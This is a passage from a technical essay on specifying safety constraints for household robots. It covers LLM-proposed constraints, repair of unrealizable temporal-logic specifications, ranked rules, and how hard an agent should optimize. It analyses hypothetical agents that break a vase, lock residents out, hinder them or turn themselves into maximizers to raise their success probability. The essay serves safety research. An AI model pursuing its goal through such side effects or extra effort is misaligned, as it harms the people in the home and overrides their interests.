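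Some good proposals concern facts that the vocabulary doesn't cover. LogicGuard generates many of its household propositions automatically, including whether an object is burnt, cooked, dusty, frozen, stained, open or sliced. The list has no proposition for "broken", so the critic could write a rule about the frozen food but not about the vase. Gokhale and colleagues found that propositions with too little expressive power were the most common cause of LogicGuard's failures on household tasks. In their example, an agent has to put four plates into four boxes, one in each. With a separate proposition for each plate-box pair, the critic has to account for all 24 possible arrangements. A single proposition meaning "every box has a plate" would shorten the rule.

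SafeGate issues a warning when a contract uses an unknown predicate. A warning is more useful than a substitute formula. If a model can't express "don't wake the baby" and writes `G ¬lights_on`, the author gets a clause that hinders the robot without keeping it quiet. If the author sees the original English instead, they know that the vocabulary needs a proposition for noise.

The hardest errors to find are omissions that the model and the author share. Suppose the author omits a given constraint 10% of the time and so does the model. If their omissions are independent, both omit it 1% of the time. If the model omits it half of the times that the author does, both omit it 5% of the time. Some overlap is likely, because people rarely write down what everyone takes for granted, and a model is trained on what people write. Both may also lack details about the house, such as that a freezer is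 on the same circuit as the robot's charger.

Adding more models helps only if they detect different problems. *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) describes SAFER, a system for teams of robots in which one language model plans, another identifies hazards and missing preconditions, and a third counts safety violations. If all three miss a hazard, the plan isn't changed to avoid it and the count doesn't include it.

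### Testing for hazards that nobody listed

A benchmark for proposed constraints would normally start with a list of hazards and measure how many of them a system covers. Let L be the number of hazards on the list and U the number of real hazards that are missing from it. If the system covers a share a of the listed hazards and a share b of the unlisted ones, its true coverage is

$$\frac{aL + bU}{L + U}.$$

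The benchmark measures only the share of listed hazards that a language model proposes. If 40 hazards are listed and 60 are not, a model with a perfect score could have proposed anywhere from 40% to 100% of all the hazards. A model probably proposes a smaller share of the unlisted hazards than of the listed ones, since the hazards that occur to a benchmark's designers are also the ones that the model is most likely to have read about.

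SAFER's judge scores plans against 15 fixed criteria. On 40 tasks, SAFER averaged 16.8 to 20.4 violations per task with GPT-4o and 5.8 to 12.8 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, depending on the scene. The improvement is large, but these counts exclude any harm outside the 15 criteria.

RoboGuard's performance depends heavily on its list of rules. Few harmful plans got through in its designers' tests, which covered seven kinds of harmful behavior. But it accepted 39% of unsafe commands on the SafeGate benchmark and 28 of 30 in the simulator. Part of the gap may come from using RoboGuard to screen commands, since its designers built it to check plans. The new tests also included hazards that three general rules for a mobile robot were unlikely to cover. Outsiders haven't tested SafeGate in a comparable way, since the same researchers wrote its first templates and its benchmark. Obi and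 colleagues criticize hand-written constraints for being "structurally blind" to whatever the engineer didn't think to check, but a hand-written benchmark can also omit hazards its writers didn't think of.

One easy way to improve the evaluation would be to delete a third of SafeGate's templates and check whether it generates questions about the hazards they covered or assigns those hazards to templates that don't fit. This would test how SafeGate handles gaps in its library, but only for hazards that somebody has already listed.

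A test for unlisted hazards has to collect them from people who haven't seen the list. Researchers could give the system ordinary, harmless commands, save the constraints it proposes, and let a planner act on them in a range of simulated homes. They would then show the recordings to people who live in similar homes and know nothing about the system, and ask what they would object to. The score is the share of these objections that the proposed constraints cover. The residents should also see recordings of a planner without the added constraints, because otherwise they would never see the harms the constraints prevented. The researchers would also have to report how often the robot completed its task, because otherwise a system could score well by forbidding everything.

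Comparing the objections raised by two separate groups of residents gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose one group raises 40 different objections, the other raises 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The first group found 20 of the second group's 30, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all possible objections, the total is about 60. The groups raised 50 between them, which leaves about ten that neither mentioned. This calculation assumes the groups notice things independently. If both tend to overlook the same hazards, as people from similar households probably do, the true number is higher.

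## Repairing a specification that cannot be satisfied

Each clause that protects the vase, the freezer or the resident leaves the robot fewer acceptable ways to deliver the parcel, and enough of them may leave none. On a dark evening, `F delivered` and `G ¬lights_on` conflict even without any other clauses. The author then has to weaken or remove a clause. Several programs can suggest repairs, but most of them measure how much a repair changes the specification, and a small change can remove the most important protection.

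### Realizability as a game

A formula is satisfiable if at least one possible run makes it true. `G ¬window_open` is satisfiable, since the resident may leave the window alone all day, but the robot can't guarantee that the window stays closed. Realizability is a stronger condition, which requires that some controller satisfy the specification whatever the environment does, within the assumptions the author has written down. Such specifications usually have the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold".

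A program checks realizability by treating the specification as a game with infinitely many rounds. In each round, the environment sets the inputs, such as whether the window is open, and then the controller sets the outputs. The controller wins if the resulting run satisfies the specification. If no controller strategy wins against every sequence of inputs, the environment has a winning strategy, called a counter-strategy. The game covers the worst case without assuming that the resident wants to thwart the robot. A resident who stands in the hallway for the whole errand defeats the robot in the game unless an assumption rules this out, whereas in an MDP the same behavior may be improbable and lower the satisfaction probability only a little.

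Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, illustrate this with an arbiter, a controller that shares one resource between two processes. The inputs `r1` and `r2` are the processes' requests, and `a` is true when the resource is available. The outputs `g1` and `g2` grant access. There are three guarantees:

- G1: `G (r1 → F g1)`. Every request by process 1 eventually leads to a grant.
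- G2: `G (r2 → F g2)`. The same holds for process 2.
- G3: `G (¬a → (¬g1 ∧ ¬g2))`. The arbiter grants nothing while the resource is unavailable.

The three are satisfiable together, for example if the resource is always available, but they are not realizable. The environment wins by sending one request from process 1 and keeping `a` false from then on, because G1 then requires a grant eventually and G3 forbids it in every round.

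Maoz and Shalom (2021) note in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* that adding guarantees cannot make an unrealizable specification realizable, because each guarantee restricts the controller and leaves the environment as free as before. Someone who writes a guarantee for each possible harm on a list can therefore make a realizable specification unrealizable.

Every repair permits something the author had forbidden. If all runs of a controller that satisfies the repaired specification also satisfied the original, the original would have been realizable. So any such controller can produce at least one run that violates the original specification. The author needs to know which runs these are.

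### Finding the clauses that conflict

An unrealizable core is a set of guarantees that is unrealizable by itself but becomes realizable if any one of them is removed. The arbiter has two cores, {G1, G3} and {G2, G3}. Dropping G3 resolves both conflicts, but dropping G1 leaves the conflict between G2 and G3. Maoz and Shalom point out that removing or weakening a single guarantee can make a specification realizable only if that guarantee belongs to every core.

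For the arbiter, this points to G3, the protective clause, because a prohibition that conflicts with several tasks appears in all the cores, while each task appears in only one. The clause's importance plays no part. If one task conflicts with several prohibitions instead, the task is the only single clause whose removal makes the specification satisfiable. A core identifies the clauses that conflict, but not which of them is wrong.

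To find a core, a program can split the guarantees into parts and check whether one part, or everything except that part, is still unrealizable. It continues with the smaller set until it can't remove anything else. Maoz and Shalom extend this to find all the cores. Their algorithm removes each guarantee in the first core from the full specification in turn and checks whether the rest is realizable. If it is, that guarantee belongs to every core. If not, the remaining guarantees contain another core.

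One example is a lift that serves three floors. It starts on the first floor, must not move up unless someone has pressed a button, and must visit every floor again and again. If nobody presses a button, it can't leave the first floor. This specification has six cores, and all of them include the ban on moving up without a request.

Maoz and Shalom examined 40 unrealizable specifications that students had written for Lego robots. Of these, 28 had more than one core, and four had at least 100. Someone who resolves the first conflict that the tool reports will therefore often run into another. The cores typically contained just under a fifth of the guarantees, which should make them easier to inspect, but Maoz and Shalom did not test whether engineers find them useful.

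### Repairing the arbiter

*Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (Brizzio, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) discusses two repairs of the arbiter. One adds the assumption `G F a`, that the resource is available infinitely often. The controller can then wait until `a` is true before granting access to both processes. The other replaces G3 with mutual exclusion, `G ¬(g1 ∧ g2)`, which forbids granting access to both processes at once.

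A controller that ignores its inputs can realize the version with mutual exclusion. It grants access to process 1 in every odd round and to process 2 in every even round. Every request then receives a grant at most one round later, and the two grants never coincide. But this controller grants access even while the resource is unavailable, which G3 was meant to prevent.

| Resource | Grants | Allowed by G3? | Allowed by mutual exclusion? |
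|---|---|---|---|
| Available | None or one | Yes | Yes |
| Available | Both | Yes | No |
| Unavailable | None | Yes | Yes |
| Unavailable | One | No | Yes |
| Unavailable | Both | No | No |

Kress-Gazit and Torfah use G1, G2 and mutual exclusion as an example of an incomplete specification. The alternating controller is one of the unwelcome results they show, since it issues grants that nobody requested. They also note that a synthesis tool (a program that builds a controller from a specification) reports when a specification is unrealizable but doesn't warn when one is incomplete. Replacing G3 therefore fixes an error that the tool detects but leaves the specification incomplete, which the tool doesn't detect.

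With the assumption `G F a`, a correct controller must still obey G3. A run in which the resource disappears for good satisfies the specification whatever the controller does, but the controller cannot detect such a run, because the resource could always return in the next round. If the controller granted access during an outage and the resource then kept returning, the run would satisfy the assumption and violate G3. The repair removes only the guarantee that requests are answered when the resource never comes back, which no controller could have met without violating G3.

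A third repair, which Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest, keeps G3 and needs no new assumption. It weakens G1 to

`G (r1 → ((¬a ∨ g2) W g1))`

and G2 in the same way. The operator W, "weak until", is like U except that its second part need not ever happen. After a request, process 1 has to receive a grant unless the resource is unavailable or process 2 has it. This looks harmless, but it also lets process 2 keep the resource for ever while process 1 waits, even if the resource is always available. The original G1 ruled that out.

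### Adding assumptions

A counter-strategy shows how the environment can defeat every controller, so a program can use it to work out which assumption is missing. In *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013) developed a method for GR(1), a fragment of LTL whose realizability is relatively fast to check. Their program treats the counter-strategy as a graph and looks for statements that are true of every path through it. For the lift, one such statement is that from some moment on, nobody presses a button. The negation, that people press buttons again and again, is a candidate assumption, and adding it rules out the counter-strategy. If the environment can still win, the program repeats the procedure on the new counter-strategy, up to a depth the user sets.

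To restrict the environment as little as possible, the method constructs the weakest assumption that excludes the counter-strategy, for each form of assumption and for the variables that the user selects. In the lift example, it generated the assumption that someone presses a button again and again, and a stricter one that someone presses a button after every step without a request. Alur and colleagues consider the weaker assumption more reasonable.

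Alur and colleagues also tested the method on a protocol that lets several devices share a bus on a computer chip. They deleted the assumption that the bus becomes ready for new transfers again and again, and the program proposed restoring that assumption as a repair. But another proposal implied that one of the devices never requests the bus after the first step. This makes the specification realizable because the device has no later requests to serve, but it is hardly what the specification's author intended. Alur and colleagues warn that some of the assumptions may not match the design intent.

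In the parcel house, the corresponding repair is to assume that the resident never opens the window. Unlike `G F a`, this assumption can be permanently violated at a definite moment. Once the resident opens the window, the specification requires nothing more of the robot, not even `G ¬hit_person`. A controller may also be able to satisfy a specification by causing an assumption to fail.

Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to Adapt GR(1) Specifications through Degradation*, start from an assumption that has already failed. Their arbiter has G1, G2, G3 and mutual exclusion as guarantees, and the assumption `G a`, that the resource is always available. Then, in use, it becomes unavailable. An earlier repair method responded by deleting both the assumption and G3, which left a controller free to ignore `a` altogether. Georgescu and colleagues object that this discards useful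 information, and suggest two weaker assumptions that allow all four guarantees to stay. One is `G F a`. The other is

`G ((g1 ∨ g2) → a)`,

which they read as saying that the resource may become unavailable only when neither process has a grant.

This formula is logically equivalent to G3, because "if there is a grant, the resource is available" means the same as "if the resource is unavailable, there is no grant". Read as an ordinary implication, the repaired specification therefore requires the arbiter to satisfy G3 only when G3 is true. If the arbiter issues a grant during an outage, the assumption fails and the arbiter does not violate the specification. The assumption would be reasonable if the hardware kept the resource available throughout every grant, but then the arbiter would hardly need G3.

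Georgescu and colleagues report that in all their case studies, their learning method found repairs that preserve every original guarantee. The method tries many weaker versions of a formula, whereas their baseline only drops the assumptions that have failed and the guarantees that are no longer realizable. Counting the preserved guarantees is not enough to judge such a repair. In the arbiter example, all four guarantees can remain in the text even when an assumption now ensures what one of them was meant to ensure.

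### Searching for a similar specification

Brizzio and colleagues built AuRUS, a program that can change guarantees as well as assumptions. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate specifications, creates new ones by altering formulas or combining parts of two candidates, and retains those with the highest scores. For example, it can replace a proposition with another or turn F into X. A candidate's score is a weighted sum of three numbers:

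- Its status is 1 if it is realizable, 0.5 if it is satisfiable but unrealizable, and lower if it contradicts itself.
- Its syntactic similarity measures how many subformulas it shares with the original.
- Its semantic similarity measures how many behaviors it shares with the original.

If #S is the number of runs of a fixed length that satisfy the original specification S, the semantic similarity of a candidate S′ is

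$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\#(S \land S')}{\#S} + \frac{\#(S \land S')}{\#S'}\right).$$

The first fraction falls when a candidate excludes runs the original allowed, and the second falls when it allows runs the original excluded.

In ten runs on each of 26 unrealizable specifications, AuRUS found realizable repairs every time. It produced an average of 467 repairs for the arbiter in about 15 minutes, but only three or four for the hardest specifications. Random changes produced 23 times fewer repairs on average. In four cases, including the arbiter, some of AuRUS's repairs were equivalent to ones that people had proposed. Brizzio and colleagues stress that a domain expert still has to review the results. For the arbiter, that means reviewing a large number of candidates, 467 on average, for a specification with only three clauses.

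Their program estimates the number of runs instead of counting them exactly, but this causes little error. In nine of ten test sets of 50 formulas, the estimates ranked the formulas in the same order as exact counts did. The more serious limitation is that every run has equal weight.

The arbiter is a small example of this effect. A single round has eight combinations of `a`, `g1` and `g2`. G3 allows five of them and mutual exclusion allows six, with four in common, so replacing G3 with mutual exclusion gives a similarity of 0.73. Deleting G3 allows all eight combinations and gives a similarity of 0.81. By this measure, deleting G3 is the more faithful repair even though it removes the protection entirely, because it keeps every behavior that G3 allowed.

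A radiation machine makes the problem clearer. The example is invented. In X-ray mode, the machine uses a powerful beam, and a device called a spreader has to be in place to keep the beam from burning the patient. In its other mode, the machine needs the spreader out of the way. The author writes

`G (xray → spreader_in_place)`.

This is unrealizable, because the operator can switch to X-ray mode at any time and the spreader takes a moment to swing into position. Two repairs each add one condition:

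| Repair | What the machine does while the spreader is moving |
|---|---|
| `G ((xray ∧ firing) → spreader_in_place)` | Holds its fire |
| `G ((xray ∧ ¬firing) → spreader_in_place)` | Has to fire |

Both repairs are realizable. The original clause allows six of the eight combinations of the three propositions, and each repair allows those six and one more. The extra combination is an idle machine with its spreader out of place in the first repair and a patient under the unshielded beam in the second. Both repairs have the same semantic similarity, about 0.52 over the 20 steps that Brizzio and colleagues used. With one of their better-performing weightings, the first repair would score 0.846 overall and the second 0.844. The scores differ only because the second formula contains one more negation sign.

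A designer could weight each run by the harm it involves. That would require estimating the harm of every kind of run a repair might allow, including kinds the author has not thought of.

### Weakening within limits

An author can decide in advance how far a program may relax each requirement, instead of letting it search through arbitrary formulas. This is easiest when the requirements contain numbers. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a relative of LTL for measured quantities such as altitude and battery charge, with time limits on its operators. It assigns each requirement a margin, called its robustness. If a drone has to stay above 5 metres and drops to 3, the requirement's robustness is −2.

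*Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) introduces weakSTL, which extends STL with limits on how far each requirement can be weakened. For example, the user might allow the 5-metre limit to fall to 2 metres but no lower. The user can also let a program shorten the period for which something must always be true, or lengthen the period within which something must eventually happen. When two requirements conflict during a flight, an optimizer predicts the results of the drone's possible actions. It then chooses the weakened requirements and the actions together to minimize the total loss of robustness.

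One of their simulated drones carries an organ to a hospital. It normally has to land when its battery falls below 40%. The user allows this threshold to drop to 20% but does not allow the delivery deadline to change. Another drone has to stay away from both a pursuing drone and the edge of its permitted area. In 25 random scenarios for each drone, weakening achieved better average robustness across both requirements than always giving priority to one of them. The calculation took 0.28 seconds on average, within the drone software's half-second limit for each decision.

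The limits did not always hold, however. Sometimes the second drone was already too close to avoid the boundary, so the optimizer found no solution within the limits and the system fell back on one of the conflicting actions. In the worst case, the drone violated even the minimum requirement for the boundary, though by less than under the priority method. Chu and colleagues conclude that their approach may not suit critical functions such as emergency braking, where even a slight weakening is unacceptable.

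The total that the optimizer minimizes also adds quantities in different units without weighting them, so a shortfall of one metre counts as much as a shortfall of one percentage point of battery charge. Measuring the distance in centimetres would make the optimizer less likely to relax the distance requirement. Yes-or-no facts have no margin to reduce, so the author can't weaken `G vase_intact` by a small amount without first replacing it with something measurable, such as the robot's distance from the vase.

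### Ranking the clauses

An author can also leave the clauses as they are and decide which ones the robot should break first when it can't obey all of them. In *Least-Violating Control Strategy Synthesis with Safety Rules* (2013), Tumova, Hall and colleagues describe a minimum-violation planner for tasks that are impossible without temporarily breaking some rules. Their main example is a self-driving car that may have to leave its lane to get past an obstacle. The planner looks for a route that breaks only the lowest-priority rules, for the shortest possible time.

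Suppose the parcel robot has to deliver on a dark evening, when every strategy breaks the rule about lights. The table gives invented figures for how many minutes each strategy spends breaking each rule, with the most important rule first.

| Strategy | Vase intact | Door unlocked | Lights off | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through the vase | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Lock the resident out | 0 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
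| Go round the vase and wait | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

If a planner minimizes the total, it drives through the vase. A lexicographic planner uses each column only to break ties in the earlier columns, as the answer set solver does with its levels of norms. It rejects the first strategy because of the vase and the second because of the door, and accepts 12 minutes of light. The same method works with STL if the planner compares shortfalls instead of minutes, and the planner never has to add metres to battery charge.

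Unlike a rewritten formula, a ranking keeps every clause in force when no clauses conflict. For example, the robot still has to keep the lights off when it is light outside. But someone has to get the order right, as with priorities between norms. A strict order also allows no trade-offs between levels. If avoiding hitting a person ranks highest and the planner compares probabilities, reducing the probability of hitting someone by one in a billion justifies locking the resident out all day.

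Measuring violations by their duration works poorly for irreversible harm. A vase that breaks in the last minute of an errand counts less than one that breaks in the first, although both are broken for good. For such harm, the author should measure whether the violation happens, not how long it lasts.

The task's own place in the ranking is easy to overlook. Tumova and colleagues require the vehicle to reach its goal, so it may break any of the rules if necessary. For the parcel robot, this requirement excludes staying at the door, which breaks none of the rules in the table. If the author wants the robot to give up the delivery rather than break the vase, the ranking must also include `F delivered`, below `G vase_intact`.

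### Checking a repair

Before accepting a repair, the author should look at runs that it newly allows. A solver can search for a run that satisfies the repaired specification and violates the original one, then search for another of a different kind. For the repair that replaces G3 with mutual exclusion, one result is a run in which process 1 requests access and receives it during an outage. An engineer may find this run easier to judge than the two formulas.

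A more direct test is to run the new controller against the old counter-strategy. Since the counter-strategy defeated every possible controller under the original specification, the resulting run must violate at least one original clause. In the arbiter example, the environment sends one request and then keeps the resource unavailable:

| Repair | What the controller does | Original clause it violates |
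|---|---|---|
| Assume `G F a` | Waits for ever | G1 |
| Replace G3 with mutual exclusion | Grants access during the outage | G3 |
| Weaken G1 and G2 with W | Waits for ever | G1 |

An engineer with 467 candidate repairs could sort them this way and discard any that violate G3 without reading each one. The test covers only one behavior of the environment, so it would not reveal that the repair with W lets one process keep the resource forever. The solver can reveal that by searching for newly allowed runs.

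The person who approves a weakened clause should be the one whose interests it protects. The users of the two processes want their requests answered and would gladly give up G3. If G3 is there because a technician takes the resource offline for maintenance, the technician should see the run in which the arbiter grants access during that work. The author can only arrange this if they have recorded, next to each clause, who asked for it and why. Nobody asked for the clauses that came from a default or a language model, so for those the author has to find someone the clause would protect. In the parcel house, that is usually the resident.

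New assumptions also need approval, from someone who knows the environment well enough to judge whether they are true. If an assumption has to hold at every step, such as the window staying shut, the author can add a monitor that reports when the assumption fails, and specify what the robot should do then. The author should keep the runs that people rejected and test later versions of the specification against them, because a new patch can bring back the same conflict and lead someone else to relax the same clause.

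## Choosing how hard the agent should try to satisfy the formula

Even after everyone concerned has approved a formula, the designer still has to decide how much effort the agent should put into making it true. In a house with chance events, no strategy delivers the parcel every time, so the robot can nearly always do something more to raise the probability of delivery a little.

### Maximizing the satisfaction probability

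Most methods for learning from LTL, as Shao notes, maximize the satisfaction probability. If P(π ⊨ φ) is this probability for a policy π and a formula φ, the objective is

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} P(\pi \models \varphi).$$

Maximizing the probability of satisfying the formula ranks policies by that probability alone. A policy with a probability of 0.9901 ranks above one with 0.99, regardless of its other effects on the house.

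The parcel planner would therefore still drive through the vase even if the vase were an heirloom and doing so gained only 0.0004 instead of 0.04. Giving the robot new abilities can only add to this pressure, because the maximum over a larger set of strategies is never lower than before. If the robot learns to lock the whole family out for the day and reaches 0.995 by doing so, that becomes the best strategy.

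### Why a bounded goal doesn't limit the effort

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that giving an agent a modest goal is not enough to limit its effort. A formula is a modest goal in the sense that a run either satisfies it or doesn't, and delivering the parcel twice is worth no more than delivering it once. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading guide to the book, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, trying to become more certain that there are really ten is always more valuable to it than stopping. The guide lists this under "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI redirects most resources to infrastructure at people's expense.

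Suppose there is a 0.01 chance that the robot has left the parcel in the wrong room, and each check finds nine out of ten such mistakes in time to correct them. The first check lowers the chance of failure to 0.001 and the second to 0.0001. The n-th check lowers it by 0.009 × 0.1ⁿ⁻¹, which is soon tiny but never zero. A robot that maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula therefore keeps checking for as long as it can, even if each check uses more of the household's electricity.

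The argument depends on there being uncertainty that the agent can still reduce. In an ordinary MDP the agent observes the state, so once `delivered` is true, it knows that `F delivered` is satisfied and gains nothing by checking. But `G ¬hit_person` can still fail until the errand ends, so after delivering the parcel, the robot has a reason to lock itself in the study, where there is nobody to hit. The stronger clause `F G delivered`, which stops the robot from taking the parcel back, also gives it a reason to stop the resident from carrying the parcel off. A time limit ends both incentives, so it is worth having even when the task doesn't seem to need one.

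Extra effort also has to help satisfy the formula. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft paper, disputes Bostrom's broader claim that almost any goal gives an agent reason to survive and acquire resources. It concludes that if an agent's desires are selected at random, we shouldn't give better than even odds that its choices will promote either. That argument is about unknown goals, but someone who writes a formula can calculate which strategies best satisfy it. In the parcel house, unplugging the freezer to recharge is a way of acquiring resources, but it ranks third of the four strategies, so the planner breaks the vase instead.

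### Accepting a probability that is good enough

Instead of maximizing the probability of satisfying the formula, a designer can set a threshold t and accept any policy π with P(π ⊨ φ) ≥ t. Decision theorists call this satisficing. Here the threshold applies to the probability of success rather than its value, which the formula already caps.

A threshold alone doesn't exclude the extreme policy. With t = 0.95, all four parcel strategies qualify, including the one that breaks the vase. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) made a stronger point about agents that can modify themselves. An agent that needs an expected nine paperclips could work out its own plan, or turn itself into a maximizer and let the maximizer find one. A maximizer's expected result is at least as good, so the second option also meets the target, and it may be much simpler to carry out. Armstrong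 concluded that satisficers are "as likely to be as dangerous as maximisers" unless something rules this out.

That seems too strong as a prediction. If both options meet the target, the threshold gives the agent no reason to prefer either, so the agent needs a tie-breaker, as a commenter on the post pointed out. But in some cases only maximizing will do, and another commenter gave an example. Sally needs an expected nine paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she is offered nine, which she can turn down to get ten. A Sally who accepts the first adequate offer will take the nine, so she expects only 8.5 and misses her target. If she turns herself into a maximizer before the toss, she expects exactly nine.

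Sally's problem comes from applying the threshold to each decision separately. If she chose a whole policy in advance, turning down the nine would be part of it. So the parcel robot's threshold should also apply to its policy for the whole errand. Otherwise the robot may try less hard whenever things go well and have no margin for the evenings when they go badly.

### Adding a secondary cost

A threshold becomes useful when something else decides among the policies that meet it. If C(π) is a cost, such as the number of changed facts, the designer can ask for

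$$\min_{\pi} C(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\pi \models \varphi) \ge t.$$

For the parcel errand, the result depends heavily on t:

| Required probability | Strategies that qualify | Fewest changed facts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.95 | All four | Harmless route, with none |
| Above 0.95, up to 0.97 | Vase, door, freezer | Vase and door tied, with one each |
| Above 0.97, up to 0.98 | Vase, door | Vase and door tied, with one each |
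| Above 0.98, up to 0.99 | Vase | Vase, with one |
| Above 0.99 | None | No solution |

Raising the reliability requirement slightly, from 0.95 to 0.96, excludes the only harmless strategy. The planner then has no basis for choosing between breaking the vase and locking the resident out.

An author who picks a round number in advance can't see this tradeoff. It is better to first calculate the highest probability of satisfying the formula for each number of changes, which here is 0.95 with none and 0.99 with one. The author can then ask the resident whether four extra deliveries in a hundred are worth losing a vase.

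The threshold also needs a margin, because planners often estimate probabilities from simulated runs. With 1,000 runs, an estimate near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.007. If the harmless route's true probability of satisfying the formula is 0.95 and the threshold is also 0.95, the route will fail the test about half the time by chance. With a threshold of 0.93, it will fail well under 1% of the time.

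A designer might prefer a relative threshold, such as "within 0.04 of the best", because the best achievable probability varies between houses. But the cutoff can then depend on strategies nobody wants. The harmless route just meets the cutoff of 0.95 when the best strategy reaches 0.99. If the robot could reach 0.995 by locking the family out, the cutoff would rise to 0.955 and the harmless route would no longer qualify.

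Another proposal is to aim for a target exactly. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, the summary of a research project, studies algorithms that make the expected value of a variable equal a given number. With a target of 0.95, exceeding it is as bad as falling short, so simply driving through the vase no longer qualifies because its success probability is too high. But the robot could drive through the vase and then deliberately fail to hand over about 4% of the parcels, which also gives 0.95. An exact target for the probability removes the incentive to exceed it, but the robot still needs another criterion to pick out the harmless way of reaching it.

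Like the formula, the secondary cost can miss side effects. A strategy that scratches the floor changes none of the robot's ten propositions, so it has the same secondary cost as the harmless route. Once the agent meets the threshold, it optimizes only this cost, so any mistake in how the designer measures it matters more.

### Using the formula as a constraint

In *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) use a formula to define what it means to complete the task and a reward to measure how well the agent does it, for example how little energy it uses. They look for the policy with the highest expected reward within Π*, the set of policies most likely to satisfy the formula.

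The reward only chooses among the policies in Π*, which are exactly tied for first place, so using it to penalize side effects may have no effect. In the parcel house, Π* contains only the route through the vase, so even a penalty of a million for breaking it would make no difference. A designer who wants the reward to influence the choice here must replace Π* with the set of policies above a threshold.

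In practice, Shah and colleagues maximize a sum R + λV, where R is the total discounted reward and V stands in for the satisfaction probability. V counts visits to the automaton's accepting states, with each further visit worth less than the last. They prove that the formula takes priority if

$$\lambda > \frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)},$$

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for one step, γ is the discount factor and ε is a gap in V between the best policies and all the others. The fraction compares the most that reward could ever gain with the least that leaving the best set could lose.

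Suppose that V is the satisfaction probability itself and that each changed fact reduces total reward by one. The four strategies' rewards then differ by at most 2, and the top two probabilities differ by 0.01, so any λ above 200 guarantees that the strategy most likely to satisfy the formula scores highest. The vase route scores higher than the harmless one once λ exceeds 25, which corresponds to the earlier break-even penalty of 0.04 per changed fact. The gap between the top two probabilities is usually unknown, so Shah and colleagues let the user adjust λ.

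### Ordering several objectives

*Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) includes the threshold in a ranked list of goals. The robot should first complete the task with a desired probability, then fulfill as much of it as possible if it isn't entirely feasible, and finally minimize the expected cost of its actions.

In an example from Cai and colleagues, a robot has to keep visiting two bases while avoiding obstacles, but obstacles may surround Base 1. If there is no way through, every policy has a satisfaction probability of 0, so maximizing that probability gives the robot no reason to visit Base 2 either. Cai and colleagues therefore relax the model so that the robot can revise its plan, and measure how far the revised plan violates the original task. Like the ranked clauses used for repair, this gives the robot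 some guidance when it can't satisfy the whole task. The designer could include changed facts in the cost of an action, but they would then rank below satisfying the task and limiting its violations.

Their method uses linear programs and allows policies that choose actions at random. Randomization changes the earlier result for a threshold of 0.96. A robot could take the harmless route on three errands in four and drive through the vase on the fourth, which gives

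$$0.75 \times 0.95 + 0.25 \times 0.99 = 0.96$$

and an average of only 0.25 changed facts. Mixing in the locked door instead would require using it on one errand in three. The tie between the two disappears, and the program that minimizes the average number of changes selects the vase. A designer who would find this absurd should forbid such mixtures or set a separate limit on the chance of breaking the vase.

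### Quantilizers

All these methods require somebody to specify the harm to avoid. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, limits harm without that specification. It starts from a base distribution D, which might represent how often people would choose each action in the same situation. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random. If D represents human choices, the quantilizer imitates people when q = 1, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer restricted to things people might do.

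The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor was a research fellow, reports the main guarantee in *New paper* (2015), a summary of her work. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times.

The proof takes two steps. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution and rescaling it makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely, so the quantilizer's probability Q(a) for any action a is at most D(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

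$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The bound holds even if nobody knows c, so it covers side effects that the author has not identified and the model does not represent. The quantilizer already puts as much probability on the best actions as the limit allows, so no other rule that respects the same limit on each action has a higher expected utility.

The parcel errand shows how loose the guarantee can be. Let the actions be the four strategies and the utility be the satisfaction probability. Suppose people in a careless household go round the vase 90% of the time, lock the door 6%, unplug the freezer 3% and break the vase 1%. The harm is 100 for breaking the vase, 50 for unplugging the freezer and 10 for locking the door, where one unit is worth one percentage point of satisfaction probability. The expected harm under this base distribution is then 3.1.

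| q | Chance of breaking the vase | Satisfaction probability | Expected harm | Bound on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.01 | 0.953 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.956 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.978 | 31 | 31 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.990 | 100 | 310 |

The three harmful strategies make up exactly the top 10% of the distribution, so the 0.1-quantilizer never takes the harmless route. Imitation is the best choice in this household.

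In another household, people are considerate but clumsy. They go round the vase slowly on 89.9% of errands, with a success probability of 0.85, and go round it well on 10%, with a success probability of 0.95. They break it on the remaining 0.1%. The 0.1-quantilizer goes round the vase well on 99% of errands and breaks it on 1%. Its satisfaction probability is 0.95, compared with 0.86 for imitation, and its expected harm is 1, compared with 100 for a maximizer. Quantilizing works here because harm is rare in the base distribution and some harmless strategies succeed more often than the usual one.

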